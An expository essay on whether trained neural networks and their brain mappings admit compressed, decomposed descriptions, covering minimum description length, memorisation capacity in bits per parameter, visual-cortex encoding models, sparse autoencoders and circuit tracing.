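# Whether deep neural networks can be understood through compressed, decomposed descriptions that map onto the brain

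## What would it mean to understand a trained network?

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Engineers write a training procedure that sets the weights, rather than choosing them by hand. Training starts with random weights. It then compares the network's output on some examples with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these two steps many times.

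Networks of this kind also serve as models of the brain, especially of primate vision. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular place and angle. V4 lies midway along the visual pathway, and its neurons respond to features such as curves, textures and colours. The inferotemporal cortex (IT) lies late in the pathway, and many of its neurons respond to whole objects or faces. A voxel is the smallest volume that a brain scan measures, and it pools the activity of very many neurons. An encoding model predicts recorded brain responses from the stimulus, usually as a weighted sum of the stimulus's features. The activations of a trained network can serve as those features.

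A trained network can be inspected in ways that a brain cannot. Its owner can read every weight, record every activation, switch off any unit and run the same input again. But the weights and activations alone give little insight into why the network behaves as it does. A single layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and someone who read them all would be no closer to knowing why the network labels a certain photograph of a husky as a wolf.

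In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic, who knows that a faulty thermostat can stop the coolant from circulating. The mechanic can predict which repair will work, even in cases she has not met before. Someone who understood a network in this sense could say, without running it, which photographs it would get wrong and which change to its weights would correct the errors.

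### Compression as a test

Researchers in information theory and artificial intelligence have proposed estimating this ability by how far one can shorten the description of a thing and keep it accurate. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin went further and said that comprehension is compression.

Tic-tac-toe shows the appeal of a compressed description. *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* counts 255,168 possible games. A list of them all would contain everything a player could want to know, but hardly anyone could learn to play from it. The first player can avoid losing by following three rules in order: complete a line if possible; otherwise block any line the opponent is about to complete; otherwise take the centre, or a corner if the centre is taken, or a side if no corner is free. The same rules can make the second player lose. If the opponent holds two opposite corners and the second player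 holds the centre, the rules allow the second player to take a third corner. The opponent must then block, and that block creates two threats at once. A complete account of safe play therefore needs extra rules for such cases, which make it longer.

The minimum description length principle turns this bookkeeping into arithmetic. In its simplest form, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets out, a description has two parts. One part states a model, and the other states whatever a reader who has the model still needs in order to recover the data exactly. The quantity to minimise is

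L(model) + L(data given model),

with both lengths in bits. When the model assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(data given model), so that data which the model rates as likely cost few bits and surprises cost many. A model can fail by being too crude, which makes the second term large, or by being so elaborate that the first term eats up the savings.

Grünwald illustrates the principle with 10,000-bit strings. The table shows similar cases for 1,000-bit strings, with 20 bits allowed for the instruction that specifies the kind of rule.

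| String of 1,000 bits | Model | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001, 250 times over | repeat 0001, 250 times | about 32 | 0 | about 32 |
| The same with five bits flipped | the same rule | about 32 | about 50 | about 82 |
| 200 ones scattered among 800 zeros | one bit in five is a 1 | about 30 | about 722 | about 752 |
| 1,000 tosses of a fair coin | print the string as it stands | about 20 | 1,000 | about 1,020 |

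In the first row, the pattern takes 4 bits and the number 250 takes 8. Each flipped bit in the second row adds about ten bits, since ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 positions. In the third row, the model does not specify where the ones fall, but it encodes each zero in 0.32 bits and each one in 2.32 bits, and the total is below 1,000. The coin tosses do not shrink at all, and most strings likewise have no short description, whatever language is used. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

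When the test is applied to a network, the data are the network's outputs on some range of inputs, and perhaps its activations as well. The model is the proposed account of how the network produces them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that anyone can measure the length of a program, but it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of the function that a network computes. Researchers also have to choose what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the weights that matter for a given input, and of the computation that leads from input to output. Researchers want the last of these, but the paper acknowledges that its own method, which shortens the description of the weights, targets only a proxy for it.

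### Short is not the same as readable

Anyone can compress the file that holds a network's weights, recover every number exactly and learn nothing about how the network works. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the same difficulty with an example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the tables by rewriting them in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws let us predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression always exploits some structure, and that one has to ask which. Kepler used regularities in the planets' motion. The stenographer would have used regularities in the notation, much as a zip program uses repetitions in how a computer stores the weights.

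Even a description that captures the right structure may be of little use to a reader. The program behind the count of tic-tac-toe games plays by minimax, whose one-sentence rule is to choose the move that limits the damage an ideal opponent can do. The rule is accurate for both players and needs no exceptions, but applying it to the opening move means searching the entire tree of games, which no person can do at the board. Queloz and Beckmann take a purer example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that a single axiom, written with a single connective ("not both"), is enough for all of propositional logic. The axiom fits on one line, but few people can see what it means, and a plain "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". The length of the two-part code reflects part of this difficulty, because the statements made with the system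 get longer as the system gets smaller, but it doesn't include the effort of reading.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression accompanies understanding but is not the same thing. They argue that human understanding is so compact because people have to demonstrate it to earn trust and teach it to pass it on, and both favour a few principles that one can state. Training a network for accuracy alone involves neither pressure, so they expect it to produce what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but illegibly complex. They argue from what the concept of understanding is for, and they measured no networks. Their argument also concerns the network as a model of its training data. Even if that model is opaque, the network itself may still have a readable description that someone could work out afterwards.

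### What decomposition adds

Dividing a description into parts reduces how much a reader must hold in mind at one time, though it does not by itself make the description shorter. Mechanics can use a thousand-page repair manual because each page covers one component and rarely depends on the others. If only a few parts of a network matter for a given input, the explanation of how the network handles that input can be short even when the full description is long.

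Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the strategy: researchers split the network into simpler components, form hypotheses about what each one does, test them, and revise the split if the hypotheses fail. The obvious components are the ones engineers built in, namely single units, whole layers, or attention heads, which in language models carry information from one position in the text to another. The review reports that none of these provides a natural way to divide up what a network represents. Finding better components is therefore a research problem, and it may not have a solution. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) states the goal as mapping a network's weights to algorithms that people can understand, but says it is unclear how to divide a network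 into the mechanisms that make up such algorithms, "if such mechanisms exist".

A decomposition must also be faithful, meaning that its parts function in the network as described. Researchers test this by intervention, for instance by removing a part and checking whether the output changes as the description implies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that looking only inside a network cannot settle what a part is for. Philosophers who study explanation in biology have long held that a plausible model of a system's mechanism requires observing what the whole system does, and the paper recommends doing the same for networks.

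### Three questions in one

People often ask whether networks are intelligible "in principle or in practice". This conflates three questions: whether a short, accurate description exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether a person can follow it.

A short description can exist without anyone finding it, and people can find one without being able to understand it. The string of coin tosses has no short description, so there is nothing to find or understand. The digits of π look just as patternless, yet a short program generates them, and someone who didn't know where the digits came from could easily miss it. Grünwald cites a theorem that no computer program can find the shortest description of every string, though this does not rule out finding a good description of a particular one. Nicod's axiom is a short description that somebody did find, but readers still struggle with it. A description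 can also be easy to follow but wrong in places, as the three rules of tic-tac-toe are for the second player.

A network is intelligible in principle if it has an accurate description that is short and structured enough for a person to follow, even if nobody has found it. It is intelligible in practice if people can find and follow such a description with the data, computing power and effort available to them. Pessimists argue that trained networks are not intelligible even in principle, because a network that can recognise thousands of kinds of object must store a large amount of detail that no summary can replace.

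*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists several problems in the field. Explanations are often incomplete, so researchers cannot tell whether the mechanism they have found produces a behaviour alone or together with others. Large models take much more time and resources to study. Locating and confirming a mechanism does not always let researchers control the behaviour. The review describes these problems as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", which may be right. But the problems arise in finding and using descriptions, so they cannot show that no short description exists, and the view that they can be overcome is no reason to believe that one does.

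### When the network is a model of a brain

Matching a network to a brain adds a second system that nobody understands. Networks trained to recognise objects predict the responses of visual neurons well, but prediction alone does not show that they explain how the visual system works. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues (2025) accept that deep neural networks (DNNs) predict well and ask what more an explanation would require.

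They regard the question in their title as badly posed and offer five guidelines for asking a better one. Anyone who claims that a network explains vision should say what counts as an explanation, which phenomenon the network explains, which features of the model are supposed to hold of the brain, how much of the full explanation the model contains, and what has to be intelligible to whom. They think much of the disagreement comes from leaving these points unspecified. For example, a network might help explain object recognition but be irrelevant to colour vision. An objection to a model matters only if it targets a feature that the modeller ascribes to the brain. Many believe that the order of the layers corresponds to the order of the visual areas, but nobody believes that a layer has as many units as a visual area has neurons.

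The last guideline is the most relevant to compressed and decomposed descriptions. Colaço and colleagues distinguish the intelligibility of a model from the intelligibility of its mapping to the brain, which is usually a linear regression from a layer's activations to the firing rates of neurons. Suppose researchers knew what each of 1,000 units in a layer responds to, and a weighted sum of all 1,000 predicted a certain neuron in V4. The model would be intelligible, but describing what the neuron does would still take 1,000 regression coefficients. Now suppose a single unit predicted the neuron, but nobody knew what that unit responds to. The mapping would be simple, but the neuron's function would still be unknown. A short description of a network therefore helps explain a brain only if the mapping between them is also short.

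Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an explanation has to be intelligible. Some hold that a toy model explains a system if it gives insight into how the system is organised, even if the model is inaccurate. Others, including David Kaplan and Carl Craver, one of the paper's authors, hold that a model can explain even if people barely understand it. On this second view, an opaque network could already explain part of vision, and shortening it would be a convenience. For Queloz and Beckmann, explaining is first of all an act of communication, an attempt to pass a mental model to somebody else, and nobody can get a mental model from a network they can't follow. These last two positions conflict less than they seem to, since one concerns what is true of the brain and the other concerns what a person can understand about it. But a neuroscientist who wants to know what a V4 neuron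 contributes to sight needs a description that a person can understand, so its length and structure matter under either definition.

How well someone can understand a trained network also depends on the person. Colaço and colleagues note that people who train networks professionally probably find them less mysterious than outsiders do, and that ideas one generation found unintelligible have become the basis for the next generation's work. They quote the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wanted his field to work out how a network transforms its representations from stage to stage, and also to be ready for "mechanisms that elude a concise mathematical description and an intuitive understanding".

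## Why might a trained network have no short description?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the pessimists' case in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what every line does. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they separate cats from dogs except by listing them.

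Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network may have no short description because of what it has to learn about the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so people have to learn each one separately. People also recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each. A system that performs as well as a person must contain this information, and a description that leaves it out describes a system that performs worse. If the information can't be compressed, no short description can fully account for the trained system's performance.

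The recipe for the system is still short. It consists of an architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), an objective (the quantity that training reduces or increases), and a learning rule (how each error changes the weights). Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can understand these three things and use them to build new systems, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use outside its own task. They do not claim to have proved that trained networks are unintelligible. They allow that somebody may yet invent an intermediate language in which programmers could write a vision network directly, and they also suggest looking for a proof that understanding such a network is impossible.

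### Go and ImageNet

A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe safely. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that Go needs very many, and that the value of these rules has a heavy tail, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them would still improve a great deal by learning the rest. A book of the hundred best rules would then miss much of what a strong player knows. They did not measure the tail, but they cite as evidence that people have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

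They also point to the number of possible games, but that number cannot be what makes Go hard to summarise. There are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games alone, assuming 800 moves with 100 options at each move, and knowledge that halves the number achieves almost nothing. Yet a game can have any number of positions and still have a short perfect strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning rule, which works for heaps of any size, is to write the heap sizes in binary, add them without carrying, and leave a total of zero.

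In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Its training code, the rules and the starting value of the random number generator would together regenerate every weight, provided the computers repeated each operation exactly. All of that fits in a small file, so the trained network has a short and complete description. But nobody can follow that description from beginning to end, because that would mean working through millions of games. The argument from a complicated world is stronger for networks trained on photographs or text, because a description of this kind would have to include their training data, which nobody can write down briefly.

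Engineers shrink networks by pruning, which deletes weights, and by distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that such methods could not readily shrink an ImageNet network below about 100,000 free parameters, or 400 kilobytes at 32 bits each. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of object recognition after 2012. SqueezeNet, a 2016 network of similar size, matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, in less than half a megabyte.

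Engineers have since achieved higher accuracy with little more storage. Lin and colleagues (2020), in *MCUNet*, classified over 70% of ImageNet's test images correctly on a commercial microcontroller, a chip with no more than two megabytes of permanent storage. AlexNet classified less than 60% correctly. But even half a megabyte is a million hexadecimal digits, and Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand the shrunken networks either. Engineers shrink networks to save memory and power, though, so a shorter description than any they have found may exist.

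### How many bits a network can store

Experiments on language models put numbers on the claim that networks store a great deal of incompressible detail. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a name and six attributes. A program drew the attributes at random and worked them into sentences. Because the data are random, anyone can calculate how many bits they contain. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so these five attributes take

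log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

per person. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, costs almost nothing, because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on the biographies and calculated from the models' errors the minimum number of bits they must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes all reached about 2 bits per parameter, as long as each fact came up 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances the figure fell to 1 bit.

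Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed even the structure of sentences. They trained models on random strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, so there was nothing to learn except the strings themselves. They counted as memorised the bits that the model saves in encoding a string x, whose full information content is H(x):

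memorised bits = H(x) + log₂ P(x given model).

As the researchers enlarged the data set, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the extra precision added little usable storage.

Later estimates vary with the type of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with biographies and again found about 2 bits per parameter.

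A model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a much shorter file might reproduce the model's behavior. But any description that reproduces 2 gigabytes of random facts must be at least 2 gigabytes long, which as plain text would fill a million pages of 2,000 characters.

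These figures are upper limits, and a real model may store far less. Ordinary text mentions many facts fewer than 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing seven parts junk text with one part useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each of those facts appeared 100 times.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives more direct evidence about what real models contain. Li wrote 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts such as the year a minor institution opened. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits of information, which cannot be derived by reasoning. Across 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, Li cites estimates that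 a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. The link with size is partly due to how the questions were chosen, because Li dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. That filter does not so easily explain why scores did not improve over time.

### A long table with a short reader

So the premise looks sound for large language models: much of what they contain does not compress. Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion needs more than that. The telephone directory of a large city has no short description, yet a child can learn to use it in a minute. Someone who knows that the entries run alphabetically by surname understands how the directory works without knowing a single number. A network might likewise consist of a very long table of facts and a short mechanism that looks them up and combines them. Its description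 would then have two parts:

L(network) = L(mechanism) + L(table).

The full description can run to gigabytes while the mechanism fits on a few pages. Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division, splitting the account of a brain into compact principles and incompressible data. But their compact principles govern how the brain develops and learns. The reply concerns how the finished system works, which they expect we won't be able to describe compactly.

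Experiments can test whether real networks divide in this way. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised content from general skill in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They rewrote some of its weight matrices as sums of simple pieces and ranked the pieces by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's average error rises when the weights shift along a piece. A piece that many inputs rely on has high curvature, while a piece that serves one memorised passage has low curvature because it matters greatly for that passage but hardly affects the average. They then deleted low-curvature pieces from three layers and tested the model again.

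| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit cleanly separated recitation from reasoning, but its effect on facts was mixed. The model still recalled most common facts, while its accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Arithmetic declined more than factual recall, although people usually think of arithmetic as a procedure. In one case the edited model set out a word problem about sheep exactly as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised some sums, or it may have precise machinery for arithmetic that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The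 experiment also does not show that the surviving mechanism has a short description, since what remained was still a network with billions of weights.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports another partial separation, between using a word and being able to define it. When researchers rounded the weights of small language models very coarsely, the models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

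One can also add computation without adding weights by looping a model, which means passing its activations through the same layers several times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, looping left the capacity for storing facts at about 2 bits per parameter, but it greatly improved performance on nested arithmetic problems that the models had to solve without writing down intermediate steps. On the hardest problems, a two-layer network scored 7.5% when it ran once and 78% when it looped six times. An ordinary twelve-layer network, which does the same amount of computation, scored 35%. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained on ordinary text. Looped models with only a fraction of the weights of a standard billion-parameter model recalled fewer facts than it did but performed better on simple reasoning tasks. It seems that facts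 take up space in proportion to their number, while some procedures fit into a few layers that can be reused.

The directory comparison is weaker for vision and Go. One can look up a directory entry without the others. A vision network may distinguish a husky from a wolf by many overlapping cues about fur, snout and posture, and the same weights may both store and combine those cues. There would then be no separate mechanism for reading the cues to describe. Measurements of factual recall in language models cannot settle whether vision networks work this way.

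### Where does the brain lie on this scale?

Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether the brain is easier or harder to describe than Go. They do limit the information a brain starts with to what human DNA can hold, which is at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of that is redundant, and most of the roughly 20,000 genes probably have little to do with the brain in particular. Learned knowledge is harder to bound. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes in learning a language, which would fit into 6 million parameters at 2 bits each. Knowledge of objects could take much more. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that it might take megabytes for each kind of object. Even one megabyte for each of 30,000 kinds would make 30 gigabytes, though that figure is a guess. They add that brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks if they are strongly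 modular, nearly linear or very noisy.

Recordings from the visual cortex also suggest a complicated system. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in V1 of mice while the animals viewed 2,800 natural images. The response to each image can be treated as a point in a space with about 10,000 dimensions, one for each neuron. The researchers looked for the direction along which responses to different images varied most, then for the next, and so on. The variance along the nth direction fell roughly as 1/n, which is too slow for a few numbers to summarise the responses. If it fell exactly this way over 1,000 directions, the top ten would carry only 39% of the total variance and the top hundred 69%.

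*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) reports a similar decline in brain scans of people who viewed natural scenes. The decline extended over thousands of dimensions, many of them shared across people.

However, a short program can produce responses with many dimensions. For example, a bank of edge detectors is a rough model of V1. One formula defines them all, and a few lines of code can fill in 10,000 combinations of position, angle and size. Their responses to natural images vary in very many ways because the images do. The number of dimensions reflects how many numbers it takes to report a response, not the length of the rule that produces it. A rule can also be long when its output is simple. A Go program's estimate of who is winning is a single number, but nobody knows a short rule for calculating it. The recordings are therefore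 evidence against summarising visual cortex with a handful of axes, but they don't show how long its program is.

### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work. For example, researchers who map neural connections could focus more on circuit patterns that genes probably specify and less on exactly which neuron connects to which. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards et al., 2019), which Lillicrap and Kording co-wrote, develops this idea. It proposes explaining neural circuits by their objectives, architectures and learning rules, which engineers also specify when they build a network.

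Lillicrap and Kording reject an analogy between the brain and a gas. Temperature and pressure predict a gas's behaviour very well, even though nobody can track every atom, and many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle-level description of the working brain. Averaging over the atoms of a gas loses little that matters, because they are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. But each neuron may be unique, and its connections can reflect experience as far back as birth, so an average over neurons would discard the details that let an animal recognise a balloon. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model could be useful for something like eye movements, but they deny that it could perform the brain's harder tasks.

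Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also take gases as a model, but their programme, which they call learning mechanics, aims to describe training. A network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all open to inspection, so they see complexity as the obstacle. They expect progress from coarse statistics, such as the average error, and from idealised cases that can be solved mathematically. In a network without nonlinear steps, for instance, every layer is a matrix, and under suitable starting conditions one can calculate the whole course of training. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first.

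One of their examples concerns the size of the training steps. Suppose that along some direction in the space of weights the error is ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so w overshoots the minimum by more at every step. In experiments that used the whole data set at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there while training continued. Theorists can now largely explain why it stops rising, but not fully why it rises in the first place.

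Some of this theory already helps engineers, who can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one if they scale the starting weights and the training steps correctly with the network's width. Scaling laws predict how quickly a model's average error will fall as its size, data and computing power grow, but nobody can yet derive that rate from first principles in realistic settings. The open problems that Simon and colleagues list also include the lack of a theory of natural data and of an agreed definition of a feature. Sceptics object that people have sought such a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep networks are recent and that experiments on them are inexpensive, though they expect a theory that covers large language models to take considerable time.

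Even a complete theory of this kind would not solve Lillicrap and Kording's original puzzle. It might predict a vision network's average error before training, yet be unable to explain why the trained network mistook a particular husky for a wolf. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

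## What is gained by splitting activations into sparse features?

Biologists explain an organism in terms of its organs and cells. If mechanistic interpretability is to be the biology of neural networks, as Simon and colleagues suggest, it has to find the corresponding parts of a network. Single units are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in a vision network that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who knows only that this unit is active can't tell whether the photograph shows a cat or a car, and switching the unit off could affect how the network handles either.

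The usual explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. If only f₁ is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If f₁ and f₂ are both present at strength 1, their readings drop to 0.5. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. But the first unit changes with all three features, so you can't tell what it represents from its activation alone.

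Larger layers can hold many more features with little interference, as long as few are present at once. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 0 for perpendicular and 1 for identical. In a layer with 2,304 units, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, which is 1/48, or 0.02. If 50 features are present at strength 1, their overlaps shift the measured strength of any other feature by roughly √50/48, or 0.15. With 1,000 features present, the shift would be about 0.66, enough to make many of the measurements useless.

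Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that units can respond to unrelated things even when a network has no more features than units. Methods designed to find superposed features can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If only a few features are present at a time, one can look for a set of directions such that combining a few of them rebuilds any given activation vector. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied this idea to natural images, and the patterns they obtained resembled the edges to which many V1 neurons respond. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies it to a network's activations, using a small second network to choose the directions for each activation vector in one step.

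An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a vector of activations h and calculates a strength for every entry in a large dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of strengths, ĥ is the reconstruction, and each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in the space of activations. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets (b_enc and b_dec) to reduce

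‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets how heavily. Penalising the number of active entries would be more direct, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so it would provide no training signal. With a penalty on total strength, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every entry, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Engineers therefore fix the length of each entry at 1. The penalty still pushes strengths below the values that give the best reconstruction. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input.

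Researchers find out what a dictionary entry responds to by collecting the passages that activate it most. A language model usually writes a short label for these passages, then uses the label to predict where else the entry will be active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), dictionary entries scored higher on such a test than several alternatives. The units of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, were no more readable than random directions. Dictionary entries are also commonly called features, but they are only candidates for the features that the network uses.

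### Counting the bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a two-part code. A sender transmits the dictionary of features once, then sends only the active features and their strengths for each activation vector.

A layer in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 units wide. Suppose a dictionary of 32,768 entries describes the layer's activations, with 50 entries active at a time. Identifying one entry takes 15 bits, so listing 50 in order takes 750 bits. The order doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves log₂ 50!, or about 214 bits.

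| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The activations as they stand | 2,304 × 8 | 18,432 |
| Which 50 entries are active | 750 − 214 | about 540 |
| Their strengths | 50 × 8 | 400 |
| The dictionary, sent once | 32,768 × 2,304 × 8 | about 600 million |

The code takes about 940 bits per activation vector, a twentieth of the original. The dictionary is large, but the savings exceed its size after about 35,000 vectors, and a language model produces one vector at each layer for every token it processes. Over 500 million tokens, the dictionary adds little more than one bit per vector.

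The reconstruction error is a bigger problem. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a similar count for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. An SAE described each vector in 1,405 bits instead of 5,376, but it captured only 93% of the variance, which they acknowledge makes the comparison slightly unfair. A rough calculation suggests that correcting the errors would use up almost the whole saving. If the errors are normally distributed and evenly spread, removing 93% of the variance saves ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9, of the 7 bits that each number takes. Correcting all 768 numbers then takes about 3,900 bits, which brings the total to about 5,300. An SAE therefore gives a short description only if the network doesn't need the information the SAE leaves out.

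The count also leaves out how much a person has to read. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the step that turns the active entries into an explanation in ordinary language. At ten words per label, a full list of labels for 32,768 entries would run to over 300,000 words. A person who wants to understand one activation vector needs only 50 of those labels, provided that each entry means the same thing whatever else is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this condition independent additivity and consider it necessary for interpretability, in addition to brevity. The decoder meets it arithmetically because it only adds the entries up, but this doesn't establish whether the later layers of the network also treat the entries separately.

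### From representation to computation

An SAE describes what a layer represents, but not how the network computed it. Much of a language model's computation happens in its MLP layers, which transform the activations at each position in the text separately. A typical SAE feature combines very many units, each with its own nonlinear step, so tracing how one feature produces another through an MLP layer means following all of those units.

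Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders in 2024 to get round this. A transcoder learns to produce the output of an MLP layer from its input, using a much wider layer in which only a few entries are active. Each entry has an input direction e, which determines when it is active, and an output direction d, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct influence of an active entry i on an entry j in a later layer is then a single product:

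influence of i on j = zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) developed this into a method for whole models. It builds a replacement model by substituting cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers. Each transcoder feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. An attribution graph then shows how the replacement model processes one prompt, with active features as nodes and edges showing how much one feature contributed to another.

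A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, picks out a case in which asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese led to similar graphs. In each language, entries for smallness and for the idea of an opposite activated entries for largeness, and other entries, specific to the language, steered the answer towards "big", "grand" or "大". When the researchers suppressed the entries for opposites and activated entries for synonyms instead, the model gave a word that meant small, in the language of the prompt. This short account of one computation therefore correctly predicted the effect of changing it.

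Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the methods paper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps "(partially)". On a single prompt, the replacement model can match the original exactly, but only because the researchers copy over the original's attention patterns and add back the reconstruction error at every layer. Without these adjustments, the transcoder version of an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The part of the activations that the transcoders discard evidently affects the network's output.

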